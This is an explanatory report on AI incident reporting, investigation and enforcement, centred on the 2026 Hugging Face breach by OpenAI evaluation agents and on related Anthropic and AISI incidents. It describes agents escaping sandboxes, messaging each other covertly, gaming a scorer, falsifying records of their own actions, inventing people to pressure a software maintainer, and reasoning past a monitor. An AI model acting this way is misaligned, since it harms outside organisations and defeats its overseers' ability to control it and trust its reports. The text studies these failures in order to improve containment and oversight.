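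California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. This confidentiality is meant to make companies more candid, and it also keeps reports from publicizing unfixed weaknesses. Officials in either state can still share reports with other parts of government. California's attorney general, whose office is suing OpenAI, is one of the officials who can do so. A company's lawyers will probably consider this when they decide how much detail to include.

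Secrecy can also harm safety, because neither law provides for sending a report to other developers, who may have the same weakness. They would have to learn of it from the company itself, from officials acting under other powers, or from the states' annual reports, which contain only anonymised, combined information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* schedules California's first annual report for 1 January 2027, and New York's are due from a year later. If a developer reports an incident to California on 2 January 2027, it might therefore not appear in an annual report until 2028. Anonymity may also give the company little protection, since few companies train models this large.

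A better arrangement would let the authority share the technical lesson without naming the company. For example, it could warn other developers within days that agents had escaped through a certain kind of network fault, and keep the rest of the report confidential. Its staff would need to understand the fault well enough to describe it without helping attackers.

### Why a count of reports is not an incident rate

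The number of reports a developer files depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them it notices, and what share of those it reports. If one developer has 100 reportable incidents in a year, notices 20% of them and reports half of those, it files 10 reports. If a second developer has 40 incidents, notices 90% of them and reports all of those, it files 36. The second developer would look more than three times as dangerous by report count, although it had fewer than half as many incidents.

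The same problem affects trends. If a developer's incidents fall from 100 to 50 but better monitoring raises the share it detects from 20% to 60%, its reports rise from 20 to 30, assuming it reports every incident it detects. Journalists may describe this as a worsening safety record even though the record has improved.

A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of hours that agents ran or the number of tasks they completed. Ten incidents in a million hours of use is five times the rate of 20 incidents in ten million hours. Neither California nor New York requires an incident report to include any measure of use, so nobody can calculate a rate from the annual totals alone.

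A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret. If California's first annual report lists no critical safety incidents, developers may have had none, missed them, or chosen not to report them. The definition is so narrow that the report could also list none after a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems.

Reports are still useful for learning how systems fail. A single well-described incident can show that a kind of failure is possible, just as one genuine success in a capability evaluation shows that a model can do a task. Reports alone cannot establish how common the failure is or which developer is safest.

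### Mandatory reports and public databases

Public incident databases work differently from legal reporting systems. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news coverage. Contributing is voluntary, and the people who run the database cannot demand a company's logs. Anyone can read the entries, including researchers, competitors and customers.

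Mandatory reporting systems and public incident databases miss different events. A mandatory system can capture events that only the company knows about, but it covers only the listed companies and the kinds of harm in the legal definition. A database can include small developers and minor harms, but it misses events that never become public and overrepresents those that make good news stories. The two also define incidents differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses public incident records to assess risks, counts any property loss as an AI incident. The AI Act requires "serious harm" to property, so many events in public records would not trigger a legal report.

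An authority can roughly estimate under-reporting by comparing developers' reports with a public incident database. Suppose developers report 20 incidents that meet the legal definition, the database contains 15 qualifying incidents, and five appear in both. Developers have then reported one third of the qualifying incidents in the database. If they reported the same share of all qualifying incidents, the true total is about 60, and developers did not report about 40 of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

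The estimate assumes that being in one record does not affect an incident's chance of being in the other. That is doubtful, because news coverage may push a company to file a report. The overlap would then be larger than chance would produce and the estimate too low, so the authority should treat 60 as closer to a minimum. Outsiders could not do this calculation with anonymised totals, because they need to know which incidents appear in both records.

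### Should companies report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of its listed harms, so most near misses fall outside it. In California and New York, dangerous deception by a model is the only reporting trigger that requires no actual harm, so the duty to report near misses is narrow. Large developers in both states must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default, but these need not list individual events.

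The main argument for reporting near misses is that they give warning before anyone gets hurt. If a certain kind of failure causes serious harm one time in 50, an authority that hears only about serious harm has a 36% chance of receiving no report from the first 50 failures, even if companies report every case they should. With near-miss reporting, it could have heard about the first. Whether a failure causes harm also depends partly on luck. If two agents escape from their test environments in the same way, and one finds a hospital's network while the other finds an empty server, their developers have the same fault to fix.

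The arguments against a duty to report near misses are mostly practical. Agents make many small mistakes, so a vague duty could overwhelm a regulator as small as the AI Office with trivial reports. A broad duty might also discourage companies from looking for near misses, because each one they find creates paperwork and possibly evidence for a lawsuit. And a collection of reports on attacks that almost succeeded would be valuable to an attacker.

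American aviation has reduced the fear of punishment by letting pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details, instead of to the regulator that could suspend their licences. This model may transfer only partly to AI. Aviation has many airlines and pilots, so a report with the names removed is hard to trace, whereas a description of an unusual frontier model could identify its developer immediately.

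The objections are strongest against a general duty to report anything that might have gone wrong, and much weaker against a short list of specific events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, a theft of model weights or a failure of the monitoring system during a dangerous test. A company should be recording these events anyway, and a regulator could collect the less urgent ones in monthly batches. Theft of weights belongs on the list even if nobody has been hurt, because the company cannot get the stolen copy back.

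The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. National systems would also have incomplete information unless they shared reports. Uuk reports Virkkunen's warning that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to happen again. In the Medicare case, the company was American and the portal was Australian, so a report to only one government would have left the other uninformed.

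## Incident response and investigation

A company can report an incident on time and still do nothing to stop it. A report passes on information, whereas a response limits the harm, finds out why it happened and changes the system. The work has six stages:

- *Detection:* somebody notices that something is wrong.
- *Containment:* responders stop the activity and cut off its routes to other systems.
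- *Notification:* the company tells the people affected, and the authorities where the law requires it.
- *Investigation:* the company or an outsider establishes what happened and why.
- *Correction:* the company removes the causes.
- *Re-examination:* the company returns to the safety claims it made before the incident and checks which of them still hold.

These stages overlap and can work against each other, as when wiping a compromised machine destroys evidence.

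The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. Agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first signs to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Some agents also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised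 that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and told the software's developer about the flaw. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Failing to act on them was more serious than missing them. In June the tool worked, and the staff who followed up the alert found the right evaluation but let it continue. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. The July repair fixed a fault in one piece of software but did not address the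 agents' tendency to look for another way out.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also copied private data and source code. The attack is evidence about capability as well as safety. Unlike AISI's early test ranges, Hugging Face had active defenders. But the agents worked in large numbers and used leaked passwords and keys, so the breach does not show what a single agent could do.

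### Containment and notification

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July without knowing who was behind them. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AI providers' safeguards hindered the company's investigation because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. It replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

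OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research environment, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to some of OpenAI's security tools.

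On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that its agents were probably the attackers. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had disclosed its breach early, although it could not name a culprit. This helped because OpenAI's staff already knew of a breach that might fit what they had found.

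Containment continued for more than a week. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had overlooked from the same family. A company can withdraw a model completely only if it knows where every copy is running, and copies are harder to track inside a research organisation than in a public product.

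### What METR and Redwood found

Hugging Face's reconstruction from its own logs makes it hard to believe that the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt, a suspicion that the law firm Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators. The reconstruction could not show why the agents had acted as they did, because OpenAI had the record of their reasoning.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine that record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model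 and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test itself explains much of what happened. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to pass.

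Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching its datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to generate the required answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more securely would not stop agents that already have them.

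### The limits of the investigation

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI staff. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Only one visit was planned, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and eventually replaced a selection of about 285 transcripts with a much fuller set. They revised their report substantially as a result.

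OpenAI defined the period under investigation and agreed to seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The independent researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so their report does not corroborate OpenAI's account of its own response, even though the two were published together.

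OpenAI could also remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that some of their drafting and editing choices were influenced by knowing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. An aviation accident investigator with legal powers does not need an airline's invitation.

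The evidence was also difficult to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

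The Decoder reports that METR had called for a broader investigation, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. That work could take weeks or months. The public has mainly OpenAI's own findings on those points. OpenAI reports that training rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, which reinforced both behaviours, and that both became more common as training went on.

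### Correction and the restart of training

OpenAI plans to strengthen the isolation of its research systems, monitor more closely, change how it trains models, and use a single process for escalating incidents. The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff on duty to pause an activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, staff knew that agents were using the package service as a message board but let the run continue.

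OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so a fairer test would use failures that its designers had never seen. Earlier detection would achieve little if staff responded as they did on 27 June.

According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Two days before that run began, the technical report still described some controls as under development, including a tool for halting evaluations across the company. OpenAI may not have needed every improvement to restart safely. The technical report lists the kinds of restriction that apply when OpenAI switches a model back on, but not the evidence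 that would show they work. Outsiders could have judged the decision if OpenAI had published its conditions for restarting and the evidence for each.

The breach is also a reason to reconsider METR's view in June that OpenAI would probably notice more serious misbehaviour because it had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour. A month later, OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked another company. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on staff using models for coding, not on research workloads such as ExploitGym. METR's inference may still hold where OpenAI was monitoring closely, but not for the company as a whole.

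### Breaches at Anthropic and AISI

Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and AISI disclosed incidents of their own. All three had been testing cyber capabilities with safeguards reduced or switched off, but they handled internet access differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
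| Route to discovery | An alert about a later attack on OpenAI's own systems | Searches of old transcripts | An alert about unusual outgoing traffic |
| Longest delay before discovery | Nine days | More than six months | About three days |
| Known harm to others | Loss of private data, source code and credentials | Intrusions into several organisations' systems | None found |
| Independent investigation | METR and Redwood, six days on site | METR, initially for eight weeks | Planned with METR |

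On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One model mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

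Anthropic (2026) later published a fuller assessment that corrected its first account. It had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August while staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse.

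The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it catches most such incidents. If it detects a share *s* of them, its chance of finding all four is *s*⁴, which stays above 5% until *s* falls to about 47%. A search that misses half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The evidence is even weaker if Anthropic designed the search with those four cases in mind.

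Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to reckless behaviour and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. A company that accepted the first explanation might have fixed the network setting without changing the model.

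Mythos 5's reasoning also caused one of Anthropic's new monitors to miss this incident. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the old transcripts, it caught the other incidents but classified this one as harmless because the model had repeatedly stated that nothing was real. Other controls, including a new system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it. This is a reason not to rely only on monitors that read a model's reasoning, which are also central to OpenAI's plan.

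METR has a wider brief at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. The brief covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

### AISI's test and its follow-up

AISI responded much faster to its incident. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Cyber Daily dates the public disclosure to 4 August.

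AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

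Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from one agent's sustained effort, so it is more informative to count the runs in which an agent acted outside the test. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI warns that the results cannot show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

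AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, so no agent had to escape. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also not told the agents to avoid targeting real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

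AISI promised tighter network controls, monitoring during each run and checks that tasks have a permitted solution. AISI lists two follow-up publications. The first, published on 1 October, describes the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. The second, published on 23 October, analyses why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the software project and draws wider lessons for oversight.

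### Testing the test environment

A capability evaluation can cause the harm it is meant to measure, because the evaluator turns off many of the safeguards on a model that may be dangerous and encourages it to persist. OpenAI found that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, but they did not protect Hugging Face because OpenAI was not using them in the test.

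Saying that agents in an evaluation cannot affect anything outside it is a safety claim, and it needs its own evidence. An evaluator would have to show that the network blocks outside traffic, that shared services offer no way around the block, that agents cannot reach each other, and that someone will notice and stop an escape attempt in time. OpenAI had controls for most of these conditions, but one shared package service undermined the first three. Telling a model in its prompt that it has no internet access, as Anthropic's tests did, is not evidence for any of the four.

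Running a test many times makes the claim harder to support. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm outside the test, the chance of at least one such event over 20,000 independent runs is about 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. These agents were not independent, because one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others.

Evaluators can test containment directly. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which evaluators run them. In April, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had identified AISI by name despite countermeasures. Neither the benchmark nor the finding would have prevented the July incident, because agents in the July test were allowed onto the internet.

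In containment tests, evaluators must choose how strongly to contain a new model before they have measured the abilities that determine how much containment it needs. They can start with a few closely watched runs on a disconnected network, then add tools, access and more runs only as the evidence supports it. This takes longer and may understate what the model can do, since a real attacker would have internet access. Evaluators can make the tests more realistic by supplying approved copies of the tools and websites an agent needs.

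Monitoring interferes less with a capability test than blocking does. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests would spoil the test, but the same classifier could run silently and alert staff when an agent turns to a target outside the exercise. The evaluator would still see the model's full ability on the assigned task, and would have to interrupt only the runs in which the agent left the exercise.

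## How enforcement turns findings into consequences

METR and Redwood could describe how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they could not make OpenAI change anything. Evaluations, audits and incident reports likewise find or describe a problem, but the company decides what to do about it. Through enforcement, an authority with legal power can compel the company to change or impose a financial penalty.

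### From a finding to a penalty

Suppose an outside evaluator shows that a novice can get past a model's safeguards in an afternoon and obtain help with a biological weapon. Before an authority can impose an order or a penalty, it has to identify a legal duty, prove that the developer breached it and hear the developer's defence. The developer can then appeal the decision.

In the EU, the duty would come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The jailbreak alone would not prove a breach, because skilled testers can jailbreak nearly every system. The Commission would have to show that the provider's measures fell short of the Act's requirements and, to impose a fine, that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. An internal warning that managers ignored would be better evidence of negligence than any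 refusal rate. A missing training-data summary is much easier to prove, so the first fines under the Act may be for incomplete paperwork rather than for dangerous models.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It receives every document the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Unredacted documents normally go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to the provider.

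The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes, so a company that appeals risks a larger fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing or repeated, from the day it stops. Each step in an investigation, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The period starts with the breach, not its discovery, so a company that hides a single breach for five years could escape a fine. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission has drafted similar rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises and planned to adopt them by the end of 2026.

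If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement is apparent at first sight, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This would be much faster than evaluating the model and then requesting safeguards. However, a provider might challenge such an order because the power appears in the implementing regulation and not in the Act's own articles on general-purpose models.

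### How large an EU fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover *T*, the ceiling is

max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million figure applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

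| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

These are ceilings, and the Commission must set the actual amount in proportion to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take account of commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice. That gives companies a modest reason to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, even though signing does not create a presumption that they comply with the law.

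The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring an information request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access for an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be safe. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. If the fine for refusing access were much lower than the fine for a proven breach, a provider with something to hide would refuse.

Under Article 93, the Commission can only "request" safeguards, a restriction or a recall, but a provider that does not comply risks a fine.

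The AI Office can add daily payments for the AI systems it supervises until a company cooperates or complies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, these can reach 5% of average daily turnover. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover would pay up to about €2.7 million a day, reaching €600 million after 219 days. Article 101 mentions periodic payments but sets no daily rate for models.

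An order to withdraw a product could cost far more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks having to stop using a system until someone proves it compliant could hurt more than a single penalty.

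A rough calculation supports his claim. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue from one model's EU customers, withdrawing that model from the EU for about 55 days would cost it the same amount in revenue. Even a shorter suspension could be more disruptive than the fine, because customers might not come back.

### What the three states can charge

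The American state laws on frontier AI set much lower maximum penalties. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the penalty section of the RAISE Act, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, sets the same maximums as New York.

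| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Later violations | Up to $1 million each | Up to $3 million each | Up to $3 million each |
| Penalty for breaking its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for failing to report an incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for missing an audit | No | No | Yes |
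| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum fine under the AI Act would be hundreds of times that amount.

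Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, reports that New York reduced its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. California's bill also started with a $10 million maximum, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California narrowed its ban on false or misleading statements by exempting those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

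The maximum penalty could depend heavily on how a court counts violations, which the penalty sections don't explain. Suppose a developer's framework promises 20 safety tests before a release, and the developer skips all of them. If a court counts that as one violation, the maximum in California is $1 million. If it counts each skipped test separately, the maximum is $20 million in California and $58 million in New York, where the first violation would cost up to $1 million and the other 19 up to $3 million each.

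The same conduct, such as failing to report an incident, could also violate all three state laws and lead to penalties in more than one state, because the laws are similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds them close enough that a company can adapt one compliance programme to all three.

These sections provide only for monetary penalties. They don't let a court order a developer to strengthen a safeguard or withdraw a model, which the Commission can try to do. Illinois comes closest, because from 2027 it bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. But the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. A large developer could easily afford to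 treat that as a running cost.

### The federal inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a frontier AI law because it has broad authority over unfair or deceptive practices (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It did not say whether it had found any violations.

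The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Citing a source quoted by Axios, it says the subpoenas cover security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and what the companies say about privacy. The FTC also reportedly plans to question top executives and send demands to other AI companies.

The FTC could compare the marketing materials it requested with a company's internal test results and incident records to argue that the company misled its customers about safety. It wouldn't need a legal definition of a safe model to do this. Such a case would punish a false safety claim but not necessarily an unsafe model, and it would be harder to bring against a company that had promised little. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order and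 seeks penalties if the company later violates it.

State attorneys general are using similar laws. Engadget reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it violated consumer protection law. A court will decide whether OpenAI's conduct was illegal, and the company can contest the evidence.

Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Congress can demand testimony and expose failures, and what it learns may lead to new laws, but a Senate committee cannot fine a developer or order it to recall a model. The investigation does not appear to have produced any public findings so far.

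### Promises that nobody can compel

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Ruberry (2026) calls it self-regulatory in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The companies agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors, but no authority can fine a company that abandons these commitments. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

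The accord may still have some effect. It gives journalists, investors and employees a public promise to judge the companies by, and it was one of OpenAI's reasons for letting in outside assessors. If a company falsely told customers that it was keeping the promise, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC could do much less about a company that openly withdrew.

A developer can easily withdraw a promise. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

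A company that pauses while its competitors continue may lose business and influence without making the world much safer, which is a serious argument for the change. But a pledge that lapses when competition is close offers the least protection when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. A legal duty on every developer would weaken that argument, because a company that stopped would know that its competitors had to meet the same conditions.

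SB 53 goes only part of the way, because a developer can replace its framework with a weaker one instead of violating it.

Companies sometimes hold back a model without enforcement. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its newest model in September over safety concerns. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

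No authority is known to have ordered OpenAI to give up the planned release. It did so because of its own evidence, which is what a safety framework should make a company do. The decision shows that internal evaluations can affect a release when managers are willing to act on them. It is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough, since OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could have reversed the decision. The company was also under federal investigation and facing public anger over the summer's break-ins, so fear of enforcement may have influenced the decision.

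### No fines yet under the new laws

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public fine or corrective order against a developer under a law written for frontier AI. The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its information requests, and it must issue preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits were unfinished.

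The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June rested on national security grounds, so it did not enforce a frontier AI law.

The absence of fines after four months of EU enforcement is not surprising, but it worries people who wanted an early example. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The three-month mark passed in early November 2026, and the six-month mark falls in early February 2027. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

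The Commission also faces political pressure. It showed that it is willing to penalise a large American company when it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatening retaliation. A rushed fine that the court later cancelled would also weaken deterrence, so there is a good case for spending time on the evidence, provided the Commission keeps collecting it.

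### Deterrence and the incentive to disclose less

A penalty deters a company only if the company thinks an authority might impose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would gain €50 million by skipping a month of safety work. If it expects a 10% chance of a €600 million fine, the expected cost is €60 million and the work is worth doing. At a 5% chance, the expected cost falls to €30 million and the developer profits from skipping the work. Under the American states' maximum fines, a developer certain to be punished for a single violation would still pay far less than €50 million.

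A company's chance of being punished depends partly on what it reveals. Suppose a developer in California discovers a critical safety incident and realises that it happened because staff ignored the company's framework. If it reports the incident, it might pay $1 million for violating the framework. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of getting caught, it risks that fine and another $1 million for failing to report. Counting only fines, the expected cost of silence is 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000, which is much less than the $1 million it might pay if it reports.

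This calculation overstates the problem for companies that did nothing wrong. An incident is not itself a violation of SB 53, so a developer that followed its framework can report one without admitting a breach. California also keeps incident reports out of public records. And a company caught hiding a serious incident might lose far more in customers and lawsuits than it would pay in fines. But when a developer files a report, it often cannot know what an investigator will find next.

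Penalties can also make companies say less in public. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach described warnings that its staff had failed to act on. The report helps other developers avoid the same mistakes, but lawyers could also cite it in a case against OpenAI. A company that expects its admissions to be used against it in court may publish a shorter report, or replace a precise safety claim with a vague one that nobody can test.

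Raising the chance of detection gives a company more reason to report without relying on its honesty. In the California example, reporting and silence cost the same once the chance of getting caught reaches 50%. Whistleblowers help raise that chance. Illinois will bar developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations, and the AI Office lets insiders send reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

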